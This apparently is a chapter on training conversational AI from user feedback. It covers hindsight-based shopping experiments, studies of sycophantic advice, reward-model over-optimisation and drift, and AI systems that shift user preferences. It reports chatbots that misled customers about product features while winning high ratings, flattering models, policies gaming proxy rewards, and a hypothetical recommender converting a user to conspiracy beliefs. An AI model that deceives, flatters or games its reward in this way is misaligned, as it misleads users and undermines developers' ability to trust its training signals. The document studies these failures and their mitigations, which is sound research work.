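Liang and colleagues tested the idea with shopping chatbots. A customer simulated by Llama-3.1-70B chose among three products, such as televisions, and needed one feature, such as 8K resolution. Each product had a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The chatbot could see the full list, but the customer had to ask. The customer visited two stores, decided what to buy and judged which store's service was more satisfying.

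With immediate feedback, the customer compared the stores before learning anything more. With "partial hindsight", the customer first found out whether the product they had bought met the requirement. The researchers also calculated the customer's true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product is suitable} \end{cases}$$

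If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B as the policy, either with PPO, using a reward model, or with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the preference pairs. The table gives average satisfaction, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and true utility.

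| Feedback in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO, outcomes simulated by the policy's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose as utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a \$1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its listing gave no resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the \$1,438 television. A small model's simulations were nearly as useful as a large one's (last row), which supports the claim about inaccurate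 world models.

The researchers then tested Llama-3-8B chatbots, trained with DPO, with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

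| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots, so a company that compared them in an A/B test using end-of-chat ratings would not have detected that one of them misled customers.

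### What the simulation leaves out

Partial hindsight can miss bad advice because customers learn only about the product they bought. Liang and colleagues report a case in which the customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only a \$950 model, although a \$770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer's dishwasher worked as promised, so even in hindsight they saw no reason to complain. In real life, too, a user who decides to stay in their job never finds out how quitting would have gone.

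The experiments also used small models that are now several generations old, and participants spent no money of their own. The outcomes were unusually easy to define, because a customer can check whether a television has 8K resolution and everyone agrees that paying less for it is better. The results were similar for restaurant recommendations and online courses, but those tasks also gave the customer a fixed requirement to check.

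For the job question, a simulator would have to invent a plausible year of someone's life, including the new manager, the effect on their marriage and the state of their industry. It would also need a basis for judging whether the year was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages may need simulations that adapt as events unfold. If language models tend to write happy endings for people who make bold decisions, simulated users who quit will usually look back with satisfaction. The policy cannot cause this bias, but training would still teach it to recommend quitting.

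### Agreement and willingness to apologise

Experiments with people give some evidence of how approval-seeking advice affects users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. On posts in a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

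The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. This table shows how sycophancy changed the results of that live experiment.

| Measure | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot |
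|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +1.04 points out of 7 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 points out of 7 (10% lower) |
| Rated quality of the replies | About 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for such questions | 13% higher |

The effects on judgment were larger for the imagined conflicts, where participants' belief that they were right rose by 43% and 62%. These participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Telling participants that a person had written the reply made them trust it more but did not change its influence on their judgment.

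Training on these participants' ratings would favour the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. It is less certain that this was bad for them. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they chose ambiguous conflicts for the live experiment, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. They also told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the two groups therefore reflects both flattery and condemnation, neither of which resembles the patient questioning in conversation B. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and intention to return, which participants reported minutes after the chat.

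A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), used a fairer comparison. It assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People rated the sycophantic version higher throughout. They found it more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after using it and were more willing to act on its advice.

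But by the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They had also become almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They spent no less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different from that of the other chatbot groups. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, and three weeks is too short to know whether it would grow or fade.

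### Advice that people follow

Perhaps a designer could avoid ratings and check whether users took the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when users do. They assigned 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

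By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed career advice somewhat less often than health advice. They were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% followed the advice that an automatic grader classed as most consequential.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up they scored only 0.02 lower (95% interval for the difference: −0.07 to 0.04), so the gap had effectively vanished. A reward based on mood at the end of the chat would have penalised the model for discussing problems.

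A simple hindsight rating would not have done much better. The second survey asked whether the advice had made people feel better. People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, but the gap was the same for advice about hobbies. People who act on advice may already be more motivated, or may report improvement because they think the researchers expect it.

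The advice may still have been useful. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the study does not show how either kind of conversation compares with none. The problems were mostly minor, and a single chat could solve one without affecting a general measure of well-being. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and raised their later well-being by 0.05. The study used one model with an additional filter for harmful advice, and participants reported their own behaviour, but it still gives designers good reason not to use advice-following as a proxy for welfare.

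### A mode that users choose

In their position paper, Anderson and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that developers should offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and immediate approval could remain the objective elsewhere. Users could also choose the model's role: a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. When the coach disagrees, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user should be free to overrule it.

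The easiest way to get a training signal, according to the paper, is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. This amounts to a rubric, and researchers would still have to show that its criteria predict better lives. A harder option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, then use its predictions as feedback on each turn. Anderson and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping can help spread such a signal across turns but cannot determine which outcome to aim for.

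The most expensive option is to follow users over time and prefer conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity. Researchers would first use follow-up surveys to evaluate models, and would use them as a training signal only after validating them. The paper recommends established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and questions about the particular decision.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants try short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. Still, nearly half chose one of the other chatbots after only three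 turns with each. A clear label might lead more people to do so, although the users who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one.

### Paternalism and the limits of follow-up

The most serious objection to training for well-being is that someone has to define it. A user might leave a well-paid job to care for a parent, report more stress and less satisfaction a year later, and still believe they did the right thing. A model trained on well-being questionnaires would learn to discourage that choice. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism with opt-in modes, open disagreement and the user's right to overrule the model. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. But users can overrule advice only if they notice it, and a model can also influence their decisions by mentioning some options first.

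Hindsight ratings are less paternalistic than questionnaires because users judge the outcome by their own standards. But luck affects hindsight ratings more, and the model may have changed users' standards by the time they give them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports a 28-day randomised trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, concludes that emotional support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. It also concludes that such support is better only when people choose it, which favours an opt-in mode over a new default.

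Users also have some defences of their own. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Existing models can also give good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' advice above the most popular Reddit replies overall, including on effectiveness. A developer could reasonably prefer removing sycophancy from such a model to building a new objective around contested measures of a good life.

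Follow-up raises privacy problems too. To learn whether a user resigned and how it turned out, a company must link a sensitive conversation to an identifiable person for months. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. They argue that current measures, such as engagement and retention, also affect people's lives but receive less scrutiny. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make follow-up data accurate. Volunteers who answer a survey six months later will probably differ from other users even more than people who click a thumbs-up do.

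The statistical problem is harder to solve. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month of conversations with an AI that sought a relationship with the user had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). If a better policy raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, a developer would need about 6,300 follow-up answers per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. At a 2% response rate, that means surveying 315,000 users per policy.

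Even that would only show which of two policies was better on average. Reinforcement learning requires knowing which conversations went well. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations between policies explains less than 0.1% of the variation between people, and the rest comes from everything else in their lives. The developer may also have replaced the model that gave the advice by the time the answers arrive.

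Larger effects are possible when a product has a specific purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve students' well-being. Loneliness fell in both groups over a semester, but significantly faster among students with the app. Researchers can therefore measure delayed outcomes like this and sometimes improve them. For now, these outcomes seem more useful for deciding which model to release and for checking whether an easier-to-measure reward predicts them than as the reward for each conversation.

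### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec to describe how its models should behave, and calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). According to Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), the document covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, and sets defaults for matters such as honesty, factuality, personality and style.

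Their summary mentions neither user approval nor long-term well-being, though the document contains much more than they list. For the job question, a model that is honest by default would have a reason not to tell the user that a doubtful plan is sound, but it would not necessarily ask about savings.

But the Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not the reward it uses in training. Guo and Wolfe call the document a "north star" and say that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to follow it more closely. A company can publish such a document and still train partly on thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Anthropic's work on relationship advice tied the reward more directly to the company's written principles, because a copy of Claude graded the training replies against them. Even then, a principle's effect on the model depends on how the grader interprets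 it and how much weight it has among the other rewards.

Anderson and colleagues want any company that markets a well-being mode to disclose whether it optimises that mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or later outcomes, and how it tests the result. Users could then find out whether a "coach" was trained on a different reward or only instructed to sound stricter.

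## How the reward drifts, and what keeps it stable

Even if a company discloses exactly what it optimises, the same reward may track something different a year later. Training can push the policy towards replies unlike those the reward model learned from. Users can also change, as newcomers arrive and regulars get used to the product, or the model can change what its users want. Fresh feedback helps when the policy or the user population has changed. But it can hide the model's influence on users, because people whose wants have changed will sincerely report the new ones.

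### Over-optimisation: the 2022 curve

How far can a policy train against a fixed reward model before quality falls? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human labels. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of people. Its choices between replies served as training data for proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and a GPT-3 model then trained against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted

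$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy stops being useful. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the curve looks like this:

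| KL divergence | 1 | 9 | 25 | 55 | 100 | 225 | 400 | 625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.01 | −0.55 |

The proxy's score grew roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL, so it would about double between a KL of 100 and 400. Over that range, nearly all the real gain disappeared.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out cases in which people themselves prefer the worse reply, as they may with flattery.

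### Newer reward models and judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

Rewards from LLM judges with rubrics drift too. *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's replies to a separate set of prompts. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score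 fall while the other rises.

This has also happened in a product, Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. Version 12 had a reward-model win rate against the previous version of 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long A/B test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. The reward had stopped predicting engagement, which Meta wanted it to predict. Engagement is itself a proxy, so the fall does not show that users were worse off.

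More feedback data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much true improvement a set of $M$ comparisons can support when the policy may move a KL distance of at most $K$:

$$\text{gain} \sim \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 11%. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Those experiments picked or reweighted sampled replies, which is simpler than a full reinforcement learning run.

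A flawed proxy does not always produce a peak and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every reply correctly, so choosing replies by it does no harm. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the outcome depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best replies, because optimisation ends up there.

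*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a judge that stayed accurate during training. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 samples, its average reward remained 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The tasks had an answer key, so the researchers could check every reward. A developer training a model on career advice has no answer key, and 100 steps may be too few for drift to appear.

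### When users change

The effect of novelty on user ratings fades measurably over repeated sessions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked every weekday for four weeks to versions of one model that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by about the same amount. Participants rated neither kind more helpful, at the start or later. A reward model trained on first-session ratings would therefore reward relationship-seeking nearly three times as much as one trained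 on twentieth-session ratings.

Rising expectations are harder to isolate. In the same trial, helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to political ones. The models stayed the same, so the change must have come from the users or their topics. Participants may have come to expect more, or they may have run out of problems that a chatbot could help with.

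The mix of users changes too. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. Simple information lookup fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals changed little, and most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

Over longer periods, the topics can become more sensitive. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined 300 people's donated chat histories from December 2022 to January 2026. Health topics were 33% more common with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and mental health topics were 19% more common. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found a large and growing share of expressive and multilingual use, which evaluation designed mainly for English would miss.

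A shift in what people use the model for can change the average rating even when nothing else has changed. Suppose people looking up facts give an average rating of 4.5 and people asking for advice give 3.5. If the share asking for advice grows from 20% to 40%, the average falls from 4.3 to 4.1, and a developer may try to fix the model even though it hasn't gotten worse.

GRPO compares replies to the same message, so the changed average does not affect training directly. Training suffers when the reward model is less accurate for the new users. For example, Meta's reward model gave higher scores to English replies when people wrote in Hindi. After Meta collected extra comparisons and examples of the failure, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

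Public data can be unrepresentative from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat, the source of training data for RLHI and checklist rewards, contains too many expert users and too many automated requests to represent ordinary chatbot use.

### When the model changes what users want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) treats a person's preferences as a state that an AI system can change. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current standards, but it makes him a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up Bob's scores gets the highest total by converting him. Even a perfectly accurate survey would then find that Bob is satisfied.

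Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whether Bob's earlier or later standards should count, and they find a drawback in each.

| Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Those they end up with | Ignores all earlier objections, so even quick manipulation pays |
| Those they started with | Locks them in, even if they would have changed their mind for good reasons |
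| Those they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| Those at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave little for the AI to do |
| Only the immediate reaction | Some influence pays at once, as clickbait does |
| One privileged set, such as those of a better-informed self | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of them, each preferring the AI's behaviour to its inaction | One dissenting version can rule out any help |

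Serving people's starting preferences can lead them somewhere they dislike, even though it seems like the safest choice. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Hindsight ratings expose false promises, but they rely on the preferences people end up with. If a model persuades someone to value independence over security, they may look back happily on a resignation they would have regretted under their earlier preferences.

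Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. A longer horizon lets a recommender learn that clickbait loses users' trust, but also gives it time to convert Bob.

These examples are constructed, and evidence from real users is more modest. In the trial of relationship-seeking models, sadness at the end of conversations grew by 1.9 points out of 100 per week, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, their sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points per week. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 45 of 89 active users reported more attachment to the AI at the end than at the start. So attachment can grow even as the experience gets worse, though neither study shows that training would lead a model to exploit this.

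### What the KL penalty can do

The KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve without improving the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In the invented example above, a developer would want to stop at a KL of 55, but would need the gold score to find that number.

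A KL budget that works for one training method may not suit another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than picking the best of several replies, both to improve the replies and, later, to make them worse. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. When users change, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model built for the old ones.

### Retraining on fresh conversations

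Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest replies addresses the cause of over-optimisation more directly. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. In the example, four rounds would raise the score at a KL of 400 from 0.01 to 2.78. This assumes every round gains as much as the first.

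Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a larger gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version seldom recovered.

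The reward model can also be retrained on old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this periodically, giving more weight to comparisons whose replies the current policy would be likely to write. This improved both summarisation and chat.

Meta's records show how quickly a reward model can go out of date. A model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of live-chat comparisons from its own period, but on only 50–51% of those from the next three batches, which is roughly chance. After retraining on data up to 29 December, agreement was 67% on the newest batch and 64% on the oldest. Both the chatbot and its users may have changed between batches, so these figures don't show which caused the drop. The source of the prompts also matters, since training on conversations with the latest model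 gave 10.6% more engagement depth than training on conversations with earlier versions.

Wolf and colleagues' advice to pool all the data comes from an experiment in which the gold model never changed. When users' tastes have shifted, a reward model trained on old comparisons will learn outdated preferences. Retraining also doesn't protect users from being influenced. As Carroll and colleagues point out, once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them, and the new reward model will learn to reward them.

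### Ensembles, caps and reshaped rewards

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and uses their average or lowest score, on the theory that a policy cannot easily exploit them all. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for a single round of training. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and found no significant improvement over using the latest one alone. With larger reward models, ensembles performed almost as well as pooled data. Ensembles do not correct errors that all their members share. For example, if every member has learned from heart reactions to score goodbyes highly, even the lowest score will favour replies that say "bye".

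A cap limits how much reward the policy may gain. After version 12, Meta began aiming for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a warning. Engagement recovered in the next three versions, but Meta had also changed its data and annotation guidelines to reduce emoji, so the cap may not explain all of the recovery.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes Moskovitz and colleagues' more systematic way to set a cap. The developer first trains a policy without a KL penalty and notes the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. The developer then trains a second policy to reach that proxy score while staying as close as possible to the starting model. The method needs a trustworthy gold score, and the right cap will change as users change.

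Reshaping changes the form of the reward, just as CTC-GRPO changes the form of the advantage by putting a floor on the spread. *Rubric Dropout* removes random criteria at each step, using the same subset for every attempt at a prompt so that scores stay comparable. On science questions, this slowed over-optimisation but did not stop it. The fall from the peak was 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with about 30% of criteria dropped, and 16.4 with about 50%.

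Meta also restricts where it uses user signals. It uses models that predict a thumbs-up or a continued conversation to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning, but not as the reward in reinforcement learning. One reason is that people often give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so a reward based on thumbs would undervalue the questions in conversation B.

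### Constraints in place of weighted sums

When the reward includes both approval and helpfulness, the usual method is to add them with fixed weights. Here are three ways to answer the user who wants to quit their job, with invented scores on scales with no upper limit.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Approval | 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × approval | Helpfulness at least 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and candid | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.04 | Yes |
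| Warm and candid | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.08 | Yes |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.12 | No |

Flattery gets the highest weighted sum because its extra approval outweighs the lost helpfulness. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on approval would lower flattery's score to 0.88, below both candid replies. But if training then produces a flattering reply with an approval score of 5, the sum rises to 1.32 and flattery ranks first again. With any fixed weights, a large enough gain in approval can make up for a loss of helpfulness.

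With a constraint, extra approval cannot make up for helpfulness below the minimum. If the designer maximises approval only among replies with a helpfulness of at least 1.0, the warm and candid reply is chosen, no matter how much approval a flattering reply earns. Requiring an average helpfulness of at least 1.5 would have ruled out both versions that Meta trained on heart reactions.

Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, applies this idea to harm. It trains one model to predict reward $r$ and another to predict a cost $c$, then solves

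$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) covers the general case, where training maximises some objectives and keeps others above minimum thresholds. In practice, training usually enforces these limits with a self-adjusting weight, like the voucher penalty in InteractCS-RL.

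The limit $\tau$ applies to an average, so the policy can meet it while giving a small, targeted group of users very unhelpful replies. If 98% of users get replies with a helpfulness score of 1.3 and 2% get replies scoring −5, the average is 1.17, which is above a floor of 1.0. Some later methods constrain the whole distribution of costs instead. The helpfulness score is also a proxy that the policy can learn to game, and constraining the score does not keep it up to date.

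### Reference conversations and held-out measures

When scores change, a developer needs to know whether the policy or the scorer has changed. To check the scorer, the developer can have a fixed set of reference conversations rescored. If raters gave a transcript a 5 in January and similar raters give the same transcript a 4 in July, the raters' standards have changed. To check the policy, the developer has the same judge score the policy's new replies to the same opening messages at regular intervals.

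Comparing Bradley-Terry reward models means comparing which reply each one scores higher, because their raw scores have arbitrary offsets. Four successive reward models at Meta agreed with annotators on 72–74% of the same comparisons from September 2024, so retraining had not made them less accurate on older conversations.

A fixed set of test prompts gradually stops resembling real use, as the Copilot figures suggest. Meta refreshes its prompts periodically to keep them relevant, but this breaks the comparison with earlier results. Running both the old and new sets for a while would preserve that comparison. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends keeping versioned records of rubrics, judge prompts, thresholds and normalisation. Without them, the effect of editing the judge's prompt could be mistaken for a change in users.

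A held-out measure is never used to compute the training reward. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost at least 20 times as much as the training judge, so it was affordable only for periodic checks, but these revealed the decline. Meta keeps its evaluation conversations separate from its training data and checks the reward model against a second one that compares two replies directly. The replies most worth reading have a high reward but weak support from independent measures.

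Held-out measures lose their independence with use. A developer who repeatedly picks the checkpoint with the best held-out score is optimising that score too, but more slowly. A measure can also share the reward's bias from the start, as did the A/B tests that favoured OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

Detecting a model's influence on its users requires holding out people as well as conversations. The trial of relationship-seeking models included a separate group who had one conversation and then none for a month. A company could keep a random group of users on an older model, and later ask them and users of the new model what they want from a chatbot and from their own lives. A difference between the groups would show that the new model had changed people's preferences, but the company would still have to decide which preferences to serve.
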